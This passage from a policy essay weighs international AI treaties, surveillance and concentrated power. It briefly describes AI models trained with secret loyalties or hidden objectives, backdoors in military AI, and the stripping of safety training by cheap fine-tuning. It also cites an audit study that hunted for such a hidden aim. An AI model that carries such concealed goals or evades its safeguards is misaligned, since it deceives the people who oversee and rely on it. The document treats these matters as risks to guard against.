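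Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later announced they wouldn't take action against participants. The crowd's size probably protected people better than the Act did.

The EU still has much stronger tools than most treaties provide. Its court can fine member states, and in 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. The court can do this because members depend on the EU for trade and funding and have agreed to obey its rulings. A worldwide AI treaty would have neither source of power over China or the United States.

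### Do human rights treaties change what governments do?

The evidence is discouraging. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review in which they and their colleagues examined 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but those on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. Repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

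The study also found that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency weren't associated with better results. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies almost entirely on those three.

Earlier research is more divided than this average suggests. Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries and found that joining a treaty was often associated with no improvement in conduct, and sometimes with worse conduct. Beth Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found that treaties helped more in countries moving towards democracy, where citizens could use them in court or in campaigns, than in stable dictatorships, where citizens couldn't.

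The apparent failure may partly come from how abuses are measured. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that monitors now look harder for abuses and judge them more strictly than they did decades ago, so a government that improves may receive the same score as before. Correcting for this makes the record look better, but researchers still can't easily separate a treaty's effect from a government's existing willingness to respect human rights.

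Trade may make such promises enforceable. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton found that trade agreements reduced repression when they made benefits conditional on human rights, but not when they merely mentioned them. A treaty against AI repression could likewise make access to other members' markets or chips conditional on human rights. This would be most likely to work on countries that need the access, which is also where sanctions against nuclear programmes worked best.

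Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to have larger effects, perhaps because a text that must satisfy everyone gets weaker. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signing rather than from entry into force. Negotiations might therefore influence conduct even if ratification takes years, as it has with the AI convention.

### What happened to China's surveillance companies

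In October 2019, the United States tried to punish AI repression by restricting American exports to 28 Chinese organisations that it linked to the detention and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. American suppliers needed a licence to sell parts or software to these organisations. Twenty were police bodies, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

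Annual revenue at Hikvision, the largest company, rose 60%, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, though its profit stayed at about 12 billion. It stocked up on components and found other suppliers. The younger companies had more trouble. SenseTime delayed its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021 after the United States also banned investment in it, then raised about $740 million without American investors. Megvii and Yitu both abandoned plans to list in Shanghai. Competition and heavy losses also hurt these companies, so the restrictions only partly explain their trouble.

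The pressure may have had some effect on conduct. Hikvision reportedly ended contracts for five police projects in Xinjiang in 2024, after the United States restricted the subsidiaries that ran them. But the cameras were already installed, and Chinese police had plenty of other suppliers.

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, helps explain why demand survived. They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and found that local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest in their area. They then used weather to test whether the technology reduced protest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had less of this effect in places that had bought more face recognition.

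Companies that won a contract also released about 49% more software products over the next two years, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression thus helped fund innovation, which produced better tools for repression. The measure of unrest depends on news reports, so censorship could make the technology seem to prevent more protest than it did, but censorship is unlikely to explain the growth in software.

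*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a companion paper by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy face recognition from China, particularly when they faced unrest. If only Western countries banned exports, many repressive governments could therefore still buy from China. A ban that included China would matter much more, but China would be giving up a successful industry to protect people in other countries.

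### AI-enabled coups

Seizures of power are different, because even authoritarian rulers fear some of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group take over a state:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
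- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody trains an AI to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the armed forces and ministries adopt it, the plotters can activate it later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others can catch up.

A halt would mainly prevent the last of these, since it would stop anyone from building a much better model. But developers may already have unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually start using it for their own ends. Outsiders might not know that the system exists. The MIRI draft would help because it gives inspectors access to large training runs before a company can release the resulting model.

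Whether a ruler would accept treaty rules against coups depends on who might carry one out:

| Who seizes power | How AI could help | Would an authoritarian ruler want a rule against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign enemy | Taking over military AI through a cyberattack or a backdoor | Yes |
| People at an AI company | Building a secret loyalty into a widely used model | Yes |
| Generals | Giving orders to machines that never refuse | Yes |
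| The ruler | Replacing officials who might object | No |

China's leaders have as much reason as American leaders to worry that an AI model their army uses secretly obeys someone else. A treaty could mandate tests for these secret loyalties, or specify how to perform them, without requiring any government to become more democratic. Each government would probably want to test its military models itself, but inspectors could at least check the civilian models that both countries use.

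Rules against takeovers by people already in office would be much harder to agree on. The African Union suspends members after unconstitutional changes of government, as it did after coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023. All three remained under military rule for years afterwards. The Union has been more lenient with presidents who stay in power by changing the constitution, perhaps because presidents run it. Governments that joined an AI treaty would have the same conflict of interest.

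### Could cloud providers check their customers?

Some proposals would have companies, rather than governments, apply the controls. Cloud providers could check who is renting their chips, much as banks already check their customers, and refuse police forces that are likely to use the chips for repression.

In August 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, investigated and in September cut the unit off from some of its services. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

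Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Microsoft knew who the customer was. It didn't know what the recordings were, and most customers wouldn't want it to inspect their data. A treaty could make all providers cut off such a customer at once, so that it couldn't switch to another. But almost any government can afford to buy sixteen H100s. Customer checks would mainly affect states that want the most capable models and can't run them at home.

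### Could AI refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and any AI that replaces them could be designed to do the same. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their owner tells them to break it, especially when the agents work for a government. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups. *AI governance through global red lines* gives a more ambitious example, an AI designed to be incapable of public surveillance even if its user asks for it.

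According to the same article, developers of current language models probably can't prove that a model will stay within such limits, because nobody fully understands how it works and users keep finding ways around its safeguards. Owners can also retrain a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from one of OpenAI's models by retraining it on only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can block customers who try this, but nobody can stop a government from retraining a model it has downloaded.

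Requiring models to follow the law also doesn't prevent repression that is legal, and in many countries it is legal to track dissidents. China already requires developers to show that their models won't produce forbidden content on sensitive subjects, so its government can use models' refusals to enforce censorship. A treaty could require models to follow international human rights law instead, but a model would then have to decide whether a police request is necessary and proportionate, often without knowing why the police made it.

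A company that insists on limiting how a government uses its AI may lose that government as a customer. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department and said it included similar limits. A treaty that required such limits of every developer would keep the government from simply switching suppliers, but that government would have to sign the treaty.

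Refusals by AI systems seem more useful against coups than against surveillance. A coup may depend on very capable systems throughout the army. Courts and parliament could have tested these systems beforehand, and the plotters have little time to retrain them. For surveillance, a police force can spend months adapting a simple face recognition program that cannot refuse.

### Could auditors find the misuse?

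Auditors could look for a secret loyalty in the model or for evidence of repression in the records of how people use it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This suggests that treaty inspectors would need much deeper access than a customer has. The test is only mildly reassuring, because a secret service would hide a model's loyalty more carefully than researchers running an exercise, and could withhold the training data that would reveal it.

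Auditors could check a random sample of police records. Suppose a police force makes a million face searches a year, and 1% of them target peaceful protesters. A sample of 300 searches would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But auditors may not recognise it, because the file may say that the person was suspected of blocking a road. If they recognise only one in twenty such searches, their chance of finding any falls to 14%. They would need to examine about 6,000 searches to restore the 95% chance, and they would still depend on the police to log every search.

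Courts, parliamentary committees and data protection offices already do such audits in some democracies. They can question officers and hear from the people affected, which a foreign inspector usually can't. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO calls for an international treaty with auditable verification and an independent oversight body to monitor and enforce it. Such a body could support honest national auditors and publish their findings if a government tried to silence them, but it couldn't easily do their work in a country that has none.

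### Would it help to monitor large-scale inference?

The most intrusive surveillance would need a lot of computing. Suppose a government wanted a capable language model to follow everything that 1.4 billion people say. If each person's speech comes to 20,000 word pieces a day, and the model uses 200 billion operations per word piece, the total is 5.6 × 10^24 operations a day. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that would require about 65,000 H100s running continuously.

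A cluster of that size would have to be in a declared data centre, so inspectors would know about it. They could ask what it was for, and limits on inference for any one government agency could make total surveillance of this kind impractical. But meters and network taps reveal little about the purpose of the work, so to enforce such limits, inspectors would need to know who was using the chips or read samples of what the models were processing.

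The government could also follow only a million selected people instead of 1.4 billion, which would take about 46 chips, or five with a model a tenth of the size. Inference prices have also been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If the number of chips needed for total surveillance fell as quickly, it would drop from 65,000 to between 650 and 2,600 within two years. Monitoring chips could therefore delay the worst case more than prevent it, and would do little to protect the people the government most wants to watch.

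### One treaty or two?

Negotiators could ban superintelligence and the use of AI for repression in one treaty, or pursue the two bans separately. Wagman argues for a narrow pact on catastrophes because an agreement built on broad shared principles would "collide with geopolitical reality".

How much adding a ban on repression to a treaty on superintelligent AI would increase the risk of catastrophe depends on how much it lowers the chance that governments sign. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a treaty on superintelligence alone has a 40% chance of getting both superpowers to join, that a treaty with the ban has a 15% chance, and that either would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 6 percentage points if both joined. Adding the ban then lowers the chance of agreement by 25 points, which raises the expected risk by 1.5 points (25% of 6). In return, there is a 15% chance of getting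 a ban that might not change much. If the ban lowered the chance of agreement by only two points, it would raise the expected risk by just 0.12 points, and even a modest benefit might justify it.

China might well accept a weak clause, since it has already endorsed UNESCO's non-binding call for a ban on mass surveillance. It is far less likely to accept inspections of its police or automatic trade penalties. The clauses most likely to change a government's conduct are therefore also the most likely to deter it from joining.

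In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union made legally non-binding promises on human rights in return for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. It jailed people who tried to monitor whether it kept its promises. But dissidents across the Soviet bloc used the promises to embarrass their rulers, and many historians think this helped to weaken communist rule. A mild clause in an AI treaty might help dissidents too, though today's governments know that history and can use AI to find them more easily.

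Around the same time, the US Congress set a tougher condition, allowing normal trade with the Soviet Union only if it made emigration freer. This failed at first, and the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although it had begun to fall before the law passed. The two countries' nuclear weapons agreements contained no such conditions, and several worked for years.

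A narrow treaty risks protecting the rulers who sign it. After Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, Western governments restored relations with Muammar Gaddafi, and a French company, Amesys, sold his government a system for monitoring the internet. Former prisoners later testified that interrogators had confronted them with intercepted messages. French judges have investigated the company over complicity in torture. Libya's disarmament made the world safer, but it also helped Gaddafi buy surveillance tools.

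The MIRI draft could repeat this mistake. It promises members access to chips for permitted uses, including running existing models. An authoritarian government might join, accept inspections of its training, and get more computing power for surveillance than it could outside the treaty. Other members might also avoid criticising it for fear of it leaving.

Negotiators could reduce this danger without adding a ban on repression. They could exclude police and intelligence agencies from the treaty's promise of chips, although this would give some governments a reason not to join. They could also state that nothing in the treaty prevents members from criticising or sanctioning each other over human rights. Similarly, nothing in the Council of Europe's convention can limit rights that people have under other agreements. Members could then keep restricting surveillance companies while trading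 the chips that the treaty allows. Sanctions for repression would have to stay clearly separate from those for forbidden training.

Two treaties therefore seem better than one, as long as the narrow treaty includes these protections and the rules that rulers might want anyway against secret loyalties. Governments willing to restrict their own police could write the second treaty without waiting for China or Russia. To do more than the existing convention, it would need a much narrower national security exemption, trade penalties, and a ban on exporting surveillance systems to police forces that use them for repression.

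The first countries to join the treaty would probably be those that need it least, but some of them may need it more later. Simmons's findings suggest that a treaty helps most where citizens can still go to court and organise. If a democracy joined now, its judges and opposition would have legal grounds to resist a later government that used AI surveillance against them.

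## Could the enforcement system itself serve authoritarian rule?

A treaty that does little to stop repression might also make repression easier. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would give governments tools that a repressive government would want: a register of large clusters of AI chips, a way to track leading researchers, and perhaps the power to switch off chips remotely.

At home, a government could declare a critic's work prohibited research, send inspectors into a newspaper's data centre, or cut off a university's chips during protests, and claim that the treaty required it.

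A world body with the same powers could be more dangerous, because nowhere would be outside its reach. People living under a dictatorship today can flee, publish abroad and get help from rival governments. If one council controlled advanced computing everywhere and a few ruthless governments took it over, no independent country might be able to resist. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and no court where a researcher, company or country could appeal.

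### Surveillance, world government and monopoly

This worry predates the current treaty proposals. In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city. If even one person in a million wanted to do it, ordinary policing would fail, and states might have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagined people wearing tags with cameras and microphones while AI looked for suspicious behaviour, and a world government strong enough to make every country take part. He argued that the chance of such a discovery is one reason to build this system, but he didn't recommend building it and left open whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. He also warned that political progress might end permanently if the wrong people captured a world government.

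In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that global surveillance of computing wouldn't reliably prevent a catastrophe but would enable repressive control over communication and movement. The same science underlies good and bad uses of AI, so officials would have to watch everything a scientist did. Thierer expects this to scare researchers away from useful work too. In a later blog post, he accused some policymakers of replacing a hypothetical risk from AI with a "very real" one, authoritarian control over computation and science.

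Thierer also thinks that many countries would never agree to such a system and that rogue states would ignore it. That would make a world dictatorship less likely, but a treaty that fails to stop a determined cheat could still lead to oppression in the countries that obey it.

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, calls global totalitarianism an existential risk, so anyone who proposes mass surveillance to prevent another catastrophe has to weigh this risk too. Tabarrok accepts that Bostrom was presenting only one side of the tradeoff, but still thinks Bostrom is wrong about that side.

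Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a narrower objection in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and Ball thinks this group would be a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

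Ball's objection applies most clearly to plans that name an approved builder from the start, such as the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*. The MIRI draft would stop everyone, so nobody would have that monopoly at first. But Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end with a single, globally monitored development project, whose leaders would have the power Ball fears.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology wouldn't lead to totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties didn't. It adds that if governments acted today, the ban wouldn't have to be very invasive, because cutting-edge AI needs so many specialised chips that inspectors could mostly watch data centres instead of people.

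This answer is good for now, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper. The treaty would have to cover smaller clusters and more research every year, and it would slowly come to resemble the surveillance that Bostrom described. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because few people need enriched uranium but almost everyone uses computers.

### One to ten people, or a treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but think the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled economic, military or technological power and could make their rule permanent. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts some nuclear research,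 so the treaty's powers would not be entirely new.

They don't explain how they arrived at one to ten. A company's leaders depend on employees and investors, their government could seize the company, and rivals may be only months behind. But a superintelligence might let the leaders do without the employees and resist the government, so the worry doesn't depend on the exact number.

The comparison depends on the risk of authoritarian rule from the race, which is the product of three probabilities: that the race produces superintelligence, that its makers can control it, and that they then use it to take lasting power. The figures in the table are invented, including an assumed 50% chance that people who controlled a superintelligence would misuse it in this way.

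| View | Race produces superintelligence | Makers can control it | Resulting risk of authoritarian rule | Resulting risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is unlikely | 5% | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| It is likely and controllable | 80% | 80% | 32% | 16% |
| It is likely and hard to control | 80% | 5% | 2% | 76% |

Suppose the treaty would prevent superintelligence but would itself have a 5% chance of leading to lasting authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely should then reject the treaty, but those who think it is likely and controllable should support the treaty, even if they care only about political freedom.

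MIRI's view is closest to the last row. In that row, the treaty is slightly worse for freedom than the race, but this matters little next to a 76% chance of losing control. The argument about one to ten people should therefore appeal most to people more optimistic than MIRI about controlling superintelligence. The treaty's benefit also depends on how likely it is to work. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing superintelligence, it would remove half of the race's risks and still add its own 5% risk.

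Ball doesn't fit the first row. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion. His main disagreement with MIRI is about catastrophe. In the debate, Ball put its probability at 0.01%, but he later said he made that number up on the spot.

The race could also end in a global enforcement system. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum essay, argues that the first countries to build superintelligence would stop others from following, by force if necessary. So if governments don't negotiate controls now, a winner might impose them later, with no safeguards for anyone else. This supports MIRI's case only if somebody wins the race and stays in control.

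### What would China gain?

The MIRI draft makes China, a one-party state, a founding member with a veto. The Chinese government can already watch researchers in China and close their laboratories without a treaty, so the treaty would give it more new power abroad than at home.

The draft's interviews and embedded auditors would give Chinese officials access to AI researchers in other member countries. A dissident who fled China to do AI research in Canada might have to answer questions from the government they escaped. The draft doesn't require anyone from the researcher's home state to oversee such interviews.

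The technical body must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. But the same article requires it to protect whistleblowers' identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary, and the draft doesn't specify which rule takes priority. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre, the technical body might have to send the report to Beijing. Even without a name, the report could identify the engineer through details that only a few people knew. The treaty would need a clear exception so that a government accused by a whistleblower never receives the original report.

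However, China couldn't use the council without American consent, which is a useful check while the two governments distrust each other. The check would fail if they agreed to keep smaller countries dependent on their AI, or if the United States became authoritarian too. The draft allows the council to admit more members. Giving some democracies a veto would make abuse harder, but more governments could then block the council's decisions.

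### What could keep the enforcers in check?

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their draft already includes some limits on challenge inspections. A country would have to accept at most 20 a year, unless the council changed the number, and could reject individual inspectors. The inspection team could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

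Other safeguards are possible, and each has a cost:

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that reveal only compliance | Theft of military, commercial or private secrets | Less evidence when something looks suspicious |
| Limits on scope | Controls spreading to phones, home computers or unrelated research | Gaps that grow as training gets cheaper |
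| Shared keys | One government shutting down chips alone | Delay or deadlock |
| Open designs | Hidden back doors and dependence on one manufacturer | Attackers can study the designs too |
| Courts | Officials exceeding their powers | Delay, and disputes over secret evidence |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent | Members can demand concessions for renewing them |
| Rights of appeal | Mistakes and persecution of individuals | Dangerous work may continue during the appeal |

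According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms that would enforce rules best also raise the most serious political objections. Remote shutdown, for example, would give a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, control over infrastructure that everyone else depends on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could use such controls to spy on legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny computing to political opponents. It recommends open technical standards and an enforcement system that no single government, company or regulator controls.

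A treaty could avoid much of this danger by letting inspectors check chips but not switch them off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, letting states check each other's compliance without seeing each other's secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that mechanisms used only for verification give governments no new power to restrict anyone directly. It proposes keeping enforcement features out of personal devices and having states write these limits into their laws or constitutions.

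Leaving out the off-switch protects against misuse better than a promise not to misuse it. But a government that failed the check could keep training, and other states would have to resort to sanctions or force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the opposite, a "Pause Button". Chips would need licences that the authorities could revoke, and could deactivate themselves in response to suspicious activity. This could stop a forbidden training run in time, but a false alarm or a corrupt official could also stop legitimate work. The MIRI draft lists remote shutdown by the council as one possible method for cases where nobody can verify compliance.

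Courts have restrained even the UN Security Council. It used to order states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda without giving them a hearing. In 2008, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's asset freeze against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had been unable to defend himself. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. An AI treaty could have an independent reviewer from the start, which would matter most to researchers in countries whose courts obey the ruling party.

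A ban on political misuse isn't enough without review. Interpol's rules forbid it to take part in political cases, yet governments have used its wanted notices against dissidents abroad. In 2018, Interpol deleted a notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist who had lived in Germany for years. If members of an AI treaty shared the names of people suspected of forbidden research, some would probably add their critics.

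An expiry date for the whole treaty would be risky, because a government could hide chips and wait for the treaty to end. Negotiators could instead set expiry dates only for the most dangerous powers, such as remote shutdown. Governments could still renew these powers. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then renewed some of them repeatedly until 2020. But the expiry dates did force politicians to defend the powers in public, which a treaty without expiry dates would not do.

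### How many keys should a shutdown need?

If a treaty includes an off-switch, several governments could share control of it. Cryptographers can divide a digital key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together, but fewer than k can't.

Suppose ten governments each hold a share. Each has a 20% chance of joining an abusive shutdown, perhaps because an ally asks it to, and a 70% chance of joining a justified one. If they decide independently and p is the chance that each joins, the chance that at least k join is the sum of

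C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

for every i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i governments from n.

| Keys needed, out of 10 | Chance that an abusive shutdown succeeds | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 32% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 85% |
| 8 | 0.008% | 38% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 3% |

Abuse is easy if the treaty requires few keys, but if it requires nearly all of them, the governments will usually fail to act even when they should. Requiring five or six keys works well with these numbers.

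Alliances make abuse more likely and justified shutdowns less likely to succeed. Suppose four of the ten governments always act together, and the group is as likely to join a shutdown as any single government. With five keys needed, the chance of abuse rises from 3% to 15%, because the group needs only one more government. The chance that a justified shutdown succeeds falls from 95% to 83%, because if the group refuses, five of the other six governments must agree. Negotiators should therefore consider alliances as well as the number of keys required.

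The accused government may also hold a key. If a shutdown requires five of ten keyholders, that government's refusal only lowers the chance of a justified shutdown from 95% to 90%. On a two-member council where both must agree, its refusal makes a shutdown impossible.

The result also depends on what happens when nobody acts. One option Scher and colleagues mention is chips that stop unless governments keep approving them. If all ten governments had to approve, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. If only six had to approve, a shutdown would take five refusals.

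### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would put one organisation in charge of developing advanced AI and let its members stop it. The proposal builds on the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

The organisation would gradually bring most of the computing used for advanced AI into one or a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres. Unlike the MIRI draft, which would halt development, the strategy would have the organisation try to build safe, advanced AI, pause if it couldn't, and let member states use the results for approved purposes. The organisation itself could use the most advanced systems only for limited tasks, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

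There would be several ways to stop a violator:

- **The organisation restricts access.** It could deny a state the newest models, then all advanced models, and finally computing in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes.
- **Member states use a shared off-switch.** Around 30% of them could shut down computing infrastructure, even if the organisation objected. The proposal gives this figure only as an illustration, and a final threshold could be above 50%.
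- **One state attacks.** As a last resort, a state could bomb the data centres. The organisation would put them far from cities to limit the number of deaths.

A large enough minority of members could also vote to pause AI development. The low thresholds are meant to stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project. The threat of attack is meant to work even if somebody captures the organisation.

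The proposal's case for centralisation is that competition itself threatens democracy. Governments afraid of falling behind would hand more decisions to AI, weaken democratic oversight and depend less on their citizens' work. A shared project could remove that pressure. Its early structure would copy the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliamentary assembly could dismiss. Later, members would regain control of more computing, under quotas based partly on population and need, and the organisation would mainly monitor them.

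This spreads power more widely than a council of two, but a 30% threshold seems too low. In the example above, three keys out of ten gave an abusive shutdown a 32% chance of success. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes roughly 30% of the world's countries as not free. If every country joined and had one vote, those governments might be able to shut down everyone's advanced AI, or threaten to do so to get what they wanted. A threshold above 50% would prevent this, but it would also let a majority protect a dangerous project, which the low threshold was meant to stop.

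The Coal and Steel Community is also an easier case. Its six members were democracies, and they accepted a common court that could overrule the executive. China and Russia are unlikely to accept such a court. The AI organisation would also have its greatest powers at the beginning, before anyone knew whether the checks on it worked.

Bombing is a weak final check because few countries could do it, and an organisation with the world's best AI might learn to defend itself.

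Monitoring under this strategy would go much further than under the MIRI draft. The organisation would watch every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world, which could include what ordinary people ask them. It could use this access to catch a police force using advanced AI for repression, if members had agreed to forbid that. But authoritarian members would help write the rules, and a captured organisation could use the same records to find dissidents anywhere. Governments could still run simpler surveillance systems on their own chips.

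Creating this organisation would also involve coercion. France, Britain and other European countries would build a coalition and warn uncooperative states that they would face escalating measures, from trade restrictions and sabotage up to missile strikes. The proposal's author admits that it doesn't fully solve the problem of concentrated power and is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.
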